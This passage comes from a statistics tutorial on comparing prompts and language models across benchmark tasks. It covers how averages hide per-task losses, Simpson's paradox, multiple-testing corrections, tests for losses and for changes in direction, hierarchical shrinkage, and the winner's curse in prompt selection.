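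The choice of tasks in a suite affects their weights, so it can also affect whether the average rises or falls. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) tested the effect of training models on different categories of code. The average over five question-answering tasks rose in all 60 comparisons, but every task improved in only 35. When ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA were excluded, the average over the remaining three tasks rose in only 45.

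Counting the tasks each method wins avoids weighting by task size but ignores how much each task changed. *Better than Average* (2021) recommends an alternative to the mean that, for two systems, reduces to counting the test instances on which each one scores higher. Applied to tasks, this would give Self-ICL 18 wins and direct prompting 5. The tally shows that some tasks got worse, but it counts the loss of 55 items on Temporal Sequences the same as the loss of two on Formal Fallacies.

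*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes reporting Harmony alongside accuracy. Harmony measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over the parts of a benchmark. But it describes one set of results, so two prompts could have equally even scores while doing well on different tasks. To find tasks that got worse, a reader needs the difference between the two prompts on each task.

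The same cancellation happens among the items of a single task. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted the answers that changed when an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt. On a set of 49 legal questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by only one question, but the new prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine. In five of their nine comparisons, the number of answers that changed was at least five times the net change in correct answers. Some of these changes probably came from random variation in the model's output, since Mitra and Mahmud also saw answers change when they reran an unchanged prompt.

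A reversal is less likely to be random variation if it recurs. In *DoubtBench* (2026), adding the same component to a prompt changed accuracy by −8.4 to +8.9 points, depending on the model and the family of tasks. For one Llama model, accuracy rose 5.1 points on tasks about monitoring errors and fell 8.4 points on tasks about learning new rules. The experiment generated its tasks several times from different random seeds, and 21 of the effects went in the same direction every time.

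### Cancellation is not Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is different from an average gain that hides losses on some tasks. In its most striking form, a comparison goes one way in every group and the other way when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces it to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

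A well-known medical example compares two treatments for kidney stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81/87 (93%) | 234/270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192/263 (73%) | 55/80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273/350 (78%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Treatment A was more successful than treatment B for both sizes of stone but less successful overall. Doctors had mostly given A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and B to patients with small ones. The two overall rates therefore weight the stone sizes differently.

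When two prompts answer the same items, the average can't rise if every task got worse. Each task has the same weight, N_t/N, in both averages, so the change in the average is the weighted sum of the per-task changes d_t. If every d_t is negative, the sum is negative too. Self-ICL's average rose because gains on 18 tasks outweighed losses on 5.

The guarantee fails if researchers drop replies that they can't read and one prompt produces more of them than the other. Suppose a suite has an easy task and a hard task with 100 items each, and the new prompt produces 50 unreadable replies on the hard one:

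| | Easy task | Hard task | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80/100 (80%) | 20/100 (20%) | 100/200 = 50.0% |
| New prompt, unreadable replies dropped | 78/100 (78%) | 9/50 (18%) | 87/150 = 58.0% |
| New prompt, unreadable replies counted as wrong | 78/100 (78%) | 9/100 (9%) | 87/200 = 43.5% |

When unreadable replies are dropped, the new prompt scores two points lower on each task but eight points higher on the pooled average. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because the new prompt's average includes fewer hard questions. Counting unreadable replies as wrong gives each task the same weight for both prompts, and the new prompt then scores 6.5 points lower on the pooled average.

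In this example, the task average would fall from 50% to 48% rather than reverse, because each task keeps a weight of one half. But dropping replies can distort the accuracy on a single task if most of the unreadable replies are to its harder questions. The missing items for text-bison-001 do not create this problem across tasks, because the scores are consistent with the same number of items for both prompts.

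### An average gain that came mostly from one task

Unreadable replies made a real difference to the results in *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025). The paper's system matches a task description to a cluster of similar tasks and looks up three or four prompting techniques for that cluster, always including an expert role, an emotional appeal and a reasoning method. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a prompt that combines them.

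They tested the prompts with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, running each prompt ten times. The task average was 28.0%, compared with 23.9% for the benchmark's original prompts. They report no significance test for this gain. According to their text, 15 tasks improved and 8 got worse, but their results table shows 13 gains and 10 losses. The text's list of losses leaves out SARC Triples and Word Sorting, which fell by 0.4 and 2.8 points.

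One task, Object Counting, contributed 2.6 of the roughly 4 points of average gain. Accuracy on this task, where the model keeps track of possessions through a long story, rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. The median change over the 23 tasks was only 0.3 points. The largest loss was on Geometric Shapes, where the model has to recognise a figure from the coordinates of its lines. Accuracy there fell from 33.6% to 17.6%. Ikenoue and colleagues suggest that reasoning strategies designed for language interfered with a visual problem.

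These figures exclude replies without a recognisable final answer, including those cut off at the maximum length. The new prompts produced many more such replies on some tasks. Ikenoue and colleagues also give results with these replies counted as wrong, which makes it possible to check how much the exclusion matters:

| | Original prompt | New prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra Puzzles, unreadable replies excluded | 37.8% | 40.7% | +2.9 |
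| Zebra Puzzles, counted as wrong | 37.4% | 32.8% | −4.6 |
| Task average, unreadable replies excluded | 23.9% | 28.0% | +4.1 |
| Task average, counted as wrong | 23.6% | 26.6% | +3.0 |

On Zebra Puzzles, 19.0% of replies to the new prompt had no readable answer, against 1.0% for the original. A user who got no answer to a fifth of these questions would be unlikely to consider the new prompt an improvement. Counting unreadable replies as wrong also changes Buggy Tables from a small gain to a small loss. Under that scoring, 11 tasks improved, 11 got worse and one stayed the same. The average gain over the 22 tasks other than Object Counting was 0.4 points.

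Ikenoue and colleagues also report that the harmonic mean rose from 9.7 to 12.5, which they take as a sign of stable performance on the most difficult tasks. Low scores dominate a harmonic mean, so it can rise even when performance falls on tasks with higher scores. The rise from 1.0% to 3.5% on Object Properties affected the mean about eleven times as much as the 16-point fall on Geometric Shapes.

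### Significant results in opposite directions

In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) ran McNemar's test separately on each group of items. The study compares two ways of telling human writing from AI writing, not two prompts, but the statistical problem is the same. Each of the 600 items contains a human-written passage, its real continuation and one written by a language model, and the task is to pick the real continuation.

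One method, the style embedding, converts each text into a list of numbers that describe its style and picks the continuation closest to the original passage. The other is a judge, GPT-4o, which reads all three texts and chooses. The items come from six types of text, with 100 of each. Abbas tested both methods first on continuations by GPT-4o and then on continuations by a Llama model:

| Text type | GPT-4o's texts: embedding / judge | p | Llama's texts: embedding / judge | p |
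|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% / 96% | < 0.001 | 67% / 100% | < 0.001 |
| Academic | 55% / 73% | 0.008 | 55% / 87% | < 0.001 |
| Blogs | 85% / 69% | 0.017 | 85% / 95% | 0.041 |
| News | 84% / 67% | 0.008 | 88% / 85% | 0.68 |
| TV and film scripts | 95% / 68% | < 0.001 | 88% / 91% | 0.65 |
| Podcasts | 100% / 33% | < 0.001 | 100% / 50% | < 0.001 |
| All | 81.5% / 67.7% | < 0.001 | 80.5% / 84.7% | 0.081 |

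For GPT-4o's texts, the embedding was significantly better overall, but the judge was significantly better on fiction and academic writing. The overall result depends on the mix of texts. In a collection split equally between fiction and academic articles, the judge would lead by 22 points.

The overall result for Llama's texts is not significant, but the two methods performed very differently on fiction and podcasts. When one method gets every item right, the upper and lower bounds on the number of disagreements are equal, so b and c can be calculated exactly from the accuracies. The judge was right in all 33 disagreements on fiction, and the embedding was right in all 50 on podcasts. The exact two-sided p-value for 33–0 is 2/2³³, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the published figure. Overall, the p-value of 0.081 and the judge's lead of 25 items imply about 190 disagreements, split roughly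 107 to 82. A reader who saw only that split could reasonably conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

Abbas suggests that the embedding recognises the distinctive features of speech, while the judge follows content better, and recommends combining the two. The results support choosing a method by text type, but with 100 items per type, the size of each difference is only a rough estimate.

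Opposite effects are more convincing when the groups exist before anyone sees the results, as text types and BIG-Bench Hard tasks do. Whenever some answers improve and others get worse, someone can sort the items afterwards into groups that show opposite effects. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) measured how a set of written skills changed the model Sonnet 5's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy rose by 6.60 points on 53 questions of one format and fell by 4.93 on the other 71, for an average change of about zero. The paper describes this split as post hoc. Question format could plausibly explain the difference, but a new set of questions, split the same way in advance, would test that explanation much better.

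## How can results be tested across many tasks without hiding reversals?

McNemar's test on the pooled items can show that the average changed, but not that every task moved the same way. Other tests can find losses on single tasks, count the tasks that improved or check whether the effect changes direction. They differ in their null hypotheses, and therefore in what a significant result shows:

| Null hypothesis | Method | What a significant result shows |
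|---|---|---|
| The prompts are equally accurate on this task | McNemar's test on each task, with a correction | A gain or loss on that task |
| The prompts are equally accurate over the suite's mix of items | Pooled McNemar's test | A gain or loss on average |
| No task got worse | Max-drop test, Fisher's method | A loss on at least one task |
| A new task is as likely to get worse as to improve | Sign test | A tendency that extends to similar tasks |
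| Fewer than u tasks improved | Partial conjunction test | A gain on at least u tasks |
| The effect is the same on every task | Homogeneity test | Effects that differ in size, direction or both |
| No two tasks have effects in opposite directions | Gail–Simon test | A gain on one task and a loss on another |

### A separate test for each task

The most direct method is to run a two-sided McNemar's test on each task, so that a loss can be as significant as a gain. The difficulty is the number of tests. If two prompts are equally accurate on all 23 tasks of a suite and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive among 23 independent tests is

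1 − 0.95²³ = 69%

A multiple-testing correction lowers this probability by making the threshold stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 23 tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/23, or about 0.0022. The probability of one or more false positives (the family-wise error rate) then stays at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

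Holm's procedure, published in 1979, gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and neither that result nor any later one counts as significant.

Kübler and colleagues published data that show Holm's procedure at work. They compared versions of language models rather than prompts, but the structure is the same: two systems answered the same items, and the items came from six benchmarks, which play the role of tasks. One comparison was between the basic version of Llama-3.1 8B and a pruned version, which keeps only some of the original's internal weights:

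| Benchmark | Items gained | Items lost | Change in points | Two-sided p | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 632 | −6.3 | < 0.001 | 0.0083 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,006 | 1,428 | −3.5 | < 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| MuSR | 124 | 63 | +8.1 | < 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| IFEval | 56 | 27 | +5.4 | 0.002 | 0.0167 |
| GPQA | 182 | 195 | −1.1 | 0.54 | 0.0250 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 641 | 636 | +0.1 | 0.91 | not reached |

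Four changes are significant. Pruning made the model worse at mathematics and academic questions, but better at MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Pooled accuracy fell by 2.6 points, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. Kübler and colleagues ran only one-sided tests for losses, which could not have detected the two gains.

Some results are significant under Holm's procedure but not under Bonferroni's. In Abbas's comparison of a style embedding with GPT-4o as a judge, the result for blogs had a p-value of 0.017, above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0083 for six text types. Holm's threshold for it was 0.05, because it was the largest of the six p-values and the other five had passed. All six differences therefore remain significant, four in favour of the embedding and two in favour of the judge.

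The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Holm's because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Given m p-values, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 0.05/m, and counts the k smallest as significant. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, list 12 McNemar p-values from a comparison of two programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Six pass Holm's procedure and ten pass Benjamini–Hochberg, since the tenth smallest, 0.027, is below 10 × 0.05/12 = 0.042. Holm's procedure is safer for claiming that a prompt harms a particular task, while Benjamini–Hochberg is useful for listing tasks to examine further.

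*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) used both corrections with McNemar tests on single tasks, such as counting the letters in a word. It compared Qwen3.6-27B with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking raised the model's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four solved examples. For the four-example prompt, the paper gives the ratio of the two discordant counts as 27.5. Together with the accuracies on 800 items, this implies that Qwen was right only without thinking on 55 items and only with thinking on 2. The loss is significant after Bonferroni's correction.

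How strict a correction is depends on which tests count as one family. For comparisons between models, the main text of *SyntaxBench* describes a correction over each pair's 18 combinations of task and number of examples, which gives a threshold of 0.0028. The appendix describes a correction over all pairs of models within each combination, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for the ten pairs formed by the five models with a thinking mode. Researchers should define the family before they see the results.

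Comparing many prompts on the same items quickly produces a large family of tests. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which form 780 pairs. Because the pairs share items, their results are strongly correlated, and Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary. Two other procedures did better in his simulations. Shaffer's uses the logical links between comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C), and Romano and Wolf's estimates the correlations by resampling. Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's procedure only with at least 30 items. Resampling helps less when there is one test per task, because different tasks use different items.

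All these corrections reduce power. On a 250-item task where the prompts disagree on 20% of items, Bonferroni's threshold for 23 tasks raises the minimum detectable difference from 7.9 points to about 11. Counting only the significant results can also discard strong evidence. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, imagines an algorithm that beats another on each of 1,000 data sets, never by a significant margin. It is very unlikely that all 1,000 wins are due to chance, even though any one of them could be.

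### Did any task get worse?

Kübler and colleagues propose three tests that combine evidence from several tasks. Each is a one-sided test for losses, with the null hypothesis that the two systems are equally accurate on every task. Here b_t and c_t are the numbers of items gained and lost on task t.

The pooled test adds up b_t and c_t over all T tasks and applies the exact one-sided McNemar test to the totals.

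The max-drop test calculates a standardised loss for each task,

z_t = (c_t − b_t)/√(b_t + c_t)

and takes the largest. To find out how large this maximum would be by chance, the computer replaces every discordant pair with a fair coin toss, recalculates z_t for each task and records the largest value. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated maximums at least as large as the observed one. The simulation takes account of the number of tasks, so the result needs no further correction for picking the worst one.

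Fisher's method first calculates an exact one-sided p-value, p_t, for each task. It then combines them into

χ² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. One very small p-value or several fairly small ones can make the sum large.

The three tests disagree about one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, called w8a16, which stores the model's weights as 8-bit numbers:

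| Benchmark | Items gained | Items lost | Standardised loss | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 83 | 79 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 4 | 17 | 2.84 | 0.004 |
| IFEval | 26 | 30 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 270 | 303 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | 163 | 138 | −1.44 | 0.93 |
| MuSR | 3 | 10 | 1.94 | 0.046 |
| All six | 549 | 577 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The pooled test is not significant (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test gives p = 0.014 and Fisher's method gives p = 0.013 (statistic 25.3, 12 degrees of freedom). In the pooled test, the net gain of 25 items on MMLU-Pro more than offsets the losses of 13 on GPQA and 7 on MuSR. Gains can't offset losses this way in Fisher's method, because a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum (0.14 for MMLU-Pro).

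A significant result from max-drop or Fisher's method shows that at least one benchmark got worse, but not which one. Holm's procedure, applied to the six one-sided p-values, identifies GPQA but not MuSR, whose p-value of 0.046 is above its threshold of 0.01.

Even so, the evidence against w8a16 is moderate. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. In theory this rule could raise the false positive rate to 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower. A threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167, would keep the rate at or below 5%, and w8a16 would still be flagged. But w8a16 was also one of six compressed versions of the same model. If Holm's procedure is applied to the six Fisher p-values, w8a16 is no longer flagged, because its p-value of 0.0133 is slightly above its threshold of 0.0125.

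The best test depends on how the losses are spread. Kübler and colleagues simulated suites of 1 to 20 tasks, with 500 to 10,000 items each and disagreement on 10% of items. In one scenario, every task got slightly worse, with 52% of the disagreements being losses. In another, one task got much worse, with 58% losses, and the rest did not change. The pooled test was the most powerful in the first scenario, the max-drop test was the most powerful in the second, and Fisher's method fell between them in both. A normal approximation shows how large the differences are with 20 tasks of 5,250 items, the average size in those simulations:

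| | Power of pooled test | Power of max-drop test |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks slightly worse | 99% | 45% |
| One task much worse, 19 unchanged | 20% | 82% |

In any scenario, the pooled test has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on how the researcher divides the items into tasks. The other two p-values would change if BIG-Bench Hard were counted as 23 tasks instead of one, so researchers also need to fix the division in advance for those tests.

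If a new prompt shows an average gain, a researcher could use the pooled test to look for improvement and the max-drop test to look for harm. Both tests can be significant on the same data without contradiction.

### Will the gain extend to new tasks?

The tests described so far treat the tasks as fixed, so their results apply only to more questions of the same kinds. To draw a conclusion about new kinds of question, a researcher has to treat the tasks themselves as the sample.

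Suppose a prompt truly raises accuracy by 10 points on half of a suite's equally large tasks and lowers it by 9 points on the other half. With enough questions, the average gain of half a point will almost certainly be significant in the pooled test. But accuracy on a new task of a similar kind would be as likely to fall as to rise, no matter how many questions are added to the existing tasks.

The sign test counts the tasks that improved and those that got worse, then applies the same coin-toss calculation as the exact McNemar test. Demšar recommends dividing ties equally between the two sides. On InstructGPT, Self-ICL's 18 gains and 5 losses give a one-sided p-value of 0.005, or 0.011 for a two-sided test. Self-ICL on GPT-3.5 and the automatically generated prompts that Ikenoue and colleagues tested on BIG-Bench Extra Hard each had 13 gains and 10 losses, which gives a one-sided p-value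 of 0.34. Both had a higher average than their baseline, but neither result is evidence that a new task would be more likely to improve than to get worse. With 23 tasks, a two-sided sign test is significant at the 5% level only if at least 17 change in the same direction.

Unlike the sign test, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test takes some account of the size of each change. It ranks the tasks by the absolute change in accuracy, from the smallest (rank 1) to the largest (rank T), then adds up the ranks of the gains and the ranks of the losses separately. Its null hypothesis is that the changes are symmetric around zero, in which case the two sums should be similar. If R is the smaller sum, the test statistic for a large number of tasks is

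z = [R − T(T + 1)/4] / √[T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/24]

Demšar illustrates this with two versions of a program that learns decision trees, tested on 14 data sets. The ranks in favour of the second version add up to 93 and those against it to 12. The smaller sum is below 21, the critical value for 14 data sets, so the difference is significant. The formula gives z = −2.54, or p = 0.011.

Ranks limit the influence of extreme results, which can be a strength or a weakness. Self-ICL's 22-point loss on Temporal Sequences was its largest change on InstructGPT, so it would get rank 23, and all the ranks sum to 276. A 50-point loss would get the same rank.

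For comparisons over many data sets, Demšar prefers Wilcoxon's test to a paired t-test on accuracies. One very large change in accuracy can distort a t-test, and with fewer than about 30 data sets the t-test also relies on the changes following a normal distribution, which is hard to check with so few. Average accuracy may also mean little when the tasks are very different. In a survey of papers from a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003, at most a tenth of the relevant papers in any year compared algorithms by their average over data sets. Demšar took this as a sign that researchers generally considered such averages meaningless. Papers on prompting now often report these averages as their main result.

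Tests that treat each task as one observation also assume that the tasks are an independent sample from a wider population, which is rarely true of benchmark suites. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen for being hard, and several are closely related. Counting the three versions of logical deduction as one task, and the three of tracking shuffled objects as another, would reduce Self-ICL's 23 tasks to 19.

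### How many tasks improved?

If a paper reports that a prompt helped "on 11 of 23 tasks" because 11 tests gave p-values below 0.05, that count may be too high. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 data sets on which two algorithms were equally good. In 96% of 1,000 repetitions, at least one data set had a p-value at or below 0.05, so the count was above the true number, zero.

As an alternative, they recommend partial conjunction tests, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed in 2008. The null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the N data sets have a real effect. The researcher sorts the p-values from p₍₁₎, the smallest, to p₍N₎, the largest. One version of the test builds on Bonferroni's correction:

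p = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

The other builds on Fisher's method. It leaves out the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest:

χ² = −2 × (ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎), with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom

If a result remains significant without the u − 1 strongest data sets, the researcher infers that at least one of the others has a real effect. The researcher tests u = 1, then u = 2 and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant. The last significant u is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the number of data sets with a real effect.

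In one example, Dror and colleagues compare two programs for analysing grammar, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two p-values were below 0.05. The others were between 0.08 and 0.17. The Bonferroni version of the test confirms an improvement on only one kind of text, while the Fisher version confirms improvements on at least five. To test for at least five (u = 5), the Fisher version combines the three largest p-values, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166, into a statistic of 12.9 with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.045. For u = 6, p rises to 0.08. Several weak results in the same direction can therefore support a larger count than the number of individually significant results. The test doesn't show which kinds of text improved, so Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for identifying them.

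The Fisher version requires independent data sets. When Dror and colleagues repeated their simulation with correlated results, the Fisher version overestimated the number of real effects in 23% of repetitions, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version.

The direction of each difference also matters. Another of their examples compares two models, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 23 languages. The Fisher version gives a count of 16, but MIMICK scored higher in only 13 languages, so the count must include differences in both directions. Tamil, for example, has a p-value of 0.0001, although MIMICK scored 3.4 points lower there. Of the six languages that Holm's procedure identifies, three favour MIMICK and three favour CHAR→TAG. All 23 p-values are below 0.5, as they would be if each came from a one-sided test in the direction of the observed difference. Choosing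 the direction that way would inflate the count further.

A researcher can avoid this problem by counting twice, once with one-sided p-values for gains and once with those for losses, each at the 2.5% level. For the pruned Llama model, the Bonferroni version then shows that at least two benchmarks improved and at least two got worse.

### Does the effect change direction?

If a prompt has the same effect everywhere, the share of disagreements that it wins, b_t/(b_t + c_t), should be similar on every task. A homogeneity test compares each task's share with the overall share. Let n_t = b_t + c_t, and let r be the total of b_t divided by the total of n_t. The statistic is

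χ² = Σ (b_t − n_t × r)² / [n_t × r × (1 − r)]

with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For w8a16, r is 0.488 and the statistic is 15.5 with 5 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.008. The compression affected the benchmarks differently. Equal shares don't guarantee equal changes in accuracy, which also depend on how often the prompts disagree. A researcher interested in accuracy can instead compare the tasks' accuracy differences, weighted by their standard errors. For w8a16 the result is almost the same, with p = 0.007.

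Medical statisticians distinguish quantitative interactions, where a treatment helps all groups but some more than others, from qualitative interactions, where it helps some groups and harms others. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives tamoxifen as an example of a quantitative interaction, because the drug benefits patients with two types of breast cancer but helps those with one type more. Gail and Simon, who published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985, considered quantitative ones usually less important in medicine. The same is often true of prompts. If a prompt gains 2 points on one task and 8 on another, that difference is no reason to avoid it, but a loss of 8 points on a task could be a reason.

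The formula for the Gail–Simon test appears as computer code in Held (2024), in *R/gailSimon.R*. Let d_t be the change in accuracy on task t and SE_t its standard error. The test adds up the squared standardised effects separately for gains and losses:

Q⁺ = Σ (d_t/SE_t)² over tasks with a gain

Q⁻ = Σ (d_t/SE_t)² over tasks with a loss

The smaller of the two is the test statistic, Q. It is large only if there is strong evidence both for gains and for losses. The p-value is

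p = Σ [C(T − 1, h)/2^(T − 1)] × P(χ²_h > Q), for h from 1 to T − 1

where χ²_h is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. The weights are binomial probabilities because, when there is no real effect, chance determines how many tasks appear to get worse.

For paired right-or-wrong scores, (d_t/SE_t)² is approximately (b_t − c_t)²/(b_t + c_t), which is McNemar's statistic for the task. The two Llama models give very different results:

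| | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | Gail–Simon p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w8a16 | 2.2 | 14.0 | 0.43 |
| Pruned model | 30.1 | 178.9 | 0.000002 |

The pruned model clearly improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. w8a16's effects also differ between benchmarks, but there is no good evidence that any of them is a gain. The LEADER clinical trial produced a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* reports a p-value of 0.049 for the difference in treatment effect between patients in the United States and elsewhere, and 0.40 for the Gail–Simon test.

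A high p-value from this test is weak evidence that the direction is the same on every task, because the test has low power. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes it as biased and not very powerful. Its power is especially low when only one of many tasks gets worse, since the threshold has to allow for noise on all the others. Self-ICL on InstructGPT is an example. Its published accuracies show only that Q is at least 13.6, and Q = 13.6 with 23 tasks would give p = 0.27.

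*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) proposes a range test that uses only the largest standardised gain and the largest standardised loss. The test is significant when both exceed a critical value. A false positive is most likely when one task has a huge gain and the prompt has no effect on the other 22. The critical value must then be about 2.83 to keep the probability of an apparent loss that large on any of those 22 below 5%. Self-ICL's largest standardised gain, on Navigate, is at least 3.27, and its largest standardised loss is at least 3.60. Both exceed 2.83, so the range test is significant even without b and c.

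Another way to establish a change of direction is to combine two one-sided tests. The first must reject the hypothesis that no task improved, and the second must reject the hypothesis that no task got worse. A significant pooled gain is enough for the first, because the average can't rise unless at least one task improves. The max-drop test or Holm's procedure can serve as the second. Each test can use the full 5% level. If the effect never changes direction, at least one of the hypotheses is true, so both tests can be significant only if the test of a true hypothesis gives a false positive.

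The second hypothesis also has its own one-sided version of the Gail–Simon test, which tests whether all the effects are positive. This version, described in *The FREQ Procedure*, a guide to the statistics program SAS, uses Q⁻ alone and replaces T − 1 with T in the p-value formula. For w8a16 it gives p = 0.005, again showing a loss on at least one benchmark. The p-value is approximate because GPQA and MuSR had only 21 and 13 disagreements.

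### Hierarchical models

Instead of testing each task, a hierarchical model estimates all the effects together. It assumes that the true effects on different tasks are drawn from a common distribution, usually a normal one with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The estimate for each task is a weighted average of its own result and the overall mean:

estimate for task t = w_t × d_t + (1 − w_t) × μ

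w_t = τ²/(τ² + SE_t²)

A task with few items has a large standard error, so its estimate moves, or shrinks, further towards the mean. For w8a16, a standard method of estimating the two parameters gives μ = −0.37 points and τ = 0.46 points:

| Benchmark | Observed change | Standard error | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | +0.07 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| GPQA | −1.09 | 0.38 | −0.80 |
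| IFEval | −0.74 | 1.38 | −0.41 |
| MATH | −0.66 | 0.48 | −0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.21 | 0.14 | +0.16 |
| MuSR | −0.93 | 0.48 | −0.64 |

The estimated mean effect is larger than the pooled loss of 0.11 points because MMLU-Pro contains almost half of the items but is only one of six benchmarks.

Such a model is useful because it corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking out the most extreme results. The largest observed loss in a suite is usually partly due to chance, and shrinkage reduces the estimate to account for this. The model also replaces a list of significant and non-significant tasks with an estimate and an interval for each task, and it predicts how much the effect might vary on a new task. The US Food and Drug Administration used a method of this kind to examine regional differences in the LEADER trial.

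The main objection is that shrinkage can hide a real reversal. Suppose a prompt adds 3 points on average, and the true effects vary across tasks with a standard deviation (τ) of 2 points. On a 250-item task with 20% disagreement, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the task's own result gets a weight of one third. An observed loss of 22 points would shrink to 5.3 points. That is sensible if the true effects are that similar, but a loss of 22 points is strong evidence that they are not. If the researcher estimates τ from data that include the outlier, the estimate will be larger and the loss will shrink less, but the noisy results on the other tasks will also shrink less than they should. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal reduces the problem because it allows for an occasional task with a very different effect.

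With only a few tasks, the data contain little information about τ, and the results depend heavily on the method or the prior assumptions. Arawjo also notes that models of this kind are hard to fit to small evaluations. The estimates also rely on the assumption that, before seeing the results, the researcher had no reason to expect a larger effect on one task than on another. That is doubtful for a suite that mixes logic puzzles with questions about films. A researcher can include known differences in the model, such as whether a task needs several steps of reasoning, so that each task's estimate shrinks towards the mean of similar tasks instead of the mean of the whole suite.

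## How does choosing among prompts, items and baselines create false gains?

McNemar's test assumes that researchers choose the prompts and items before they see any results. Many published comparisons instead use the prompt that scored highest, the questions that the old prompt got wrong, or the baseline that happens to give a large gain. Even when calculated correctly, the p-value can then be far too small, because this selection makes disagreements more likely to favor the new prompt even if the two prompts are equally good.

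### The best of many prompts

Suppose a researcher runs ten equally good prompts on the same benchmark. Some will score higher than others by chance. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one will score about 3.1 points above their mean on average. In general,

expected lead of the best of K prompts = κ_K × σ

where σ is the standard deviation and κ_K is the expected largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

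A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. If any two of the prompts disagree on 20% of the items in a 250-item task, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.8 points. The chance variation specific to each prompt then has a standard deviation of 2.8/√2, or 2.0 points. An easy set of items raises all ten scores together, so it doesn't affect the winner's lead.

If the researcher then compares the winner with a baseline that is just as good, a one-sided McNemar's test at the 0.05 level will give a significant result about 25% of the time. A two-sided test will wrongly favour the winner about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Holm's procedure would control the false positive rate if the researcher applied it to every prompt they tried, including the discarded ones, but the estimated gain would still be too large.

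The bias can be much larger on small sets of items. Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection items. After many rounds, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on 16 selection items than on 600 items not used in the search. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang point out that either picking the best of several candidates or reusing the same items invalidates the false positive rate of McNemar's test.

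They also tested GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically and returns the one with the best score on a set of validation items. With 16 validation items, the gains over the starting prompt were as follows:

| Task | Gain on validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' queries) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
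| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The gain on TREC was real but half as large as it appeared. With 256 validation items, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. The original GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so this bias does not affect its published gains.

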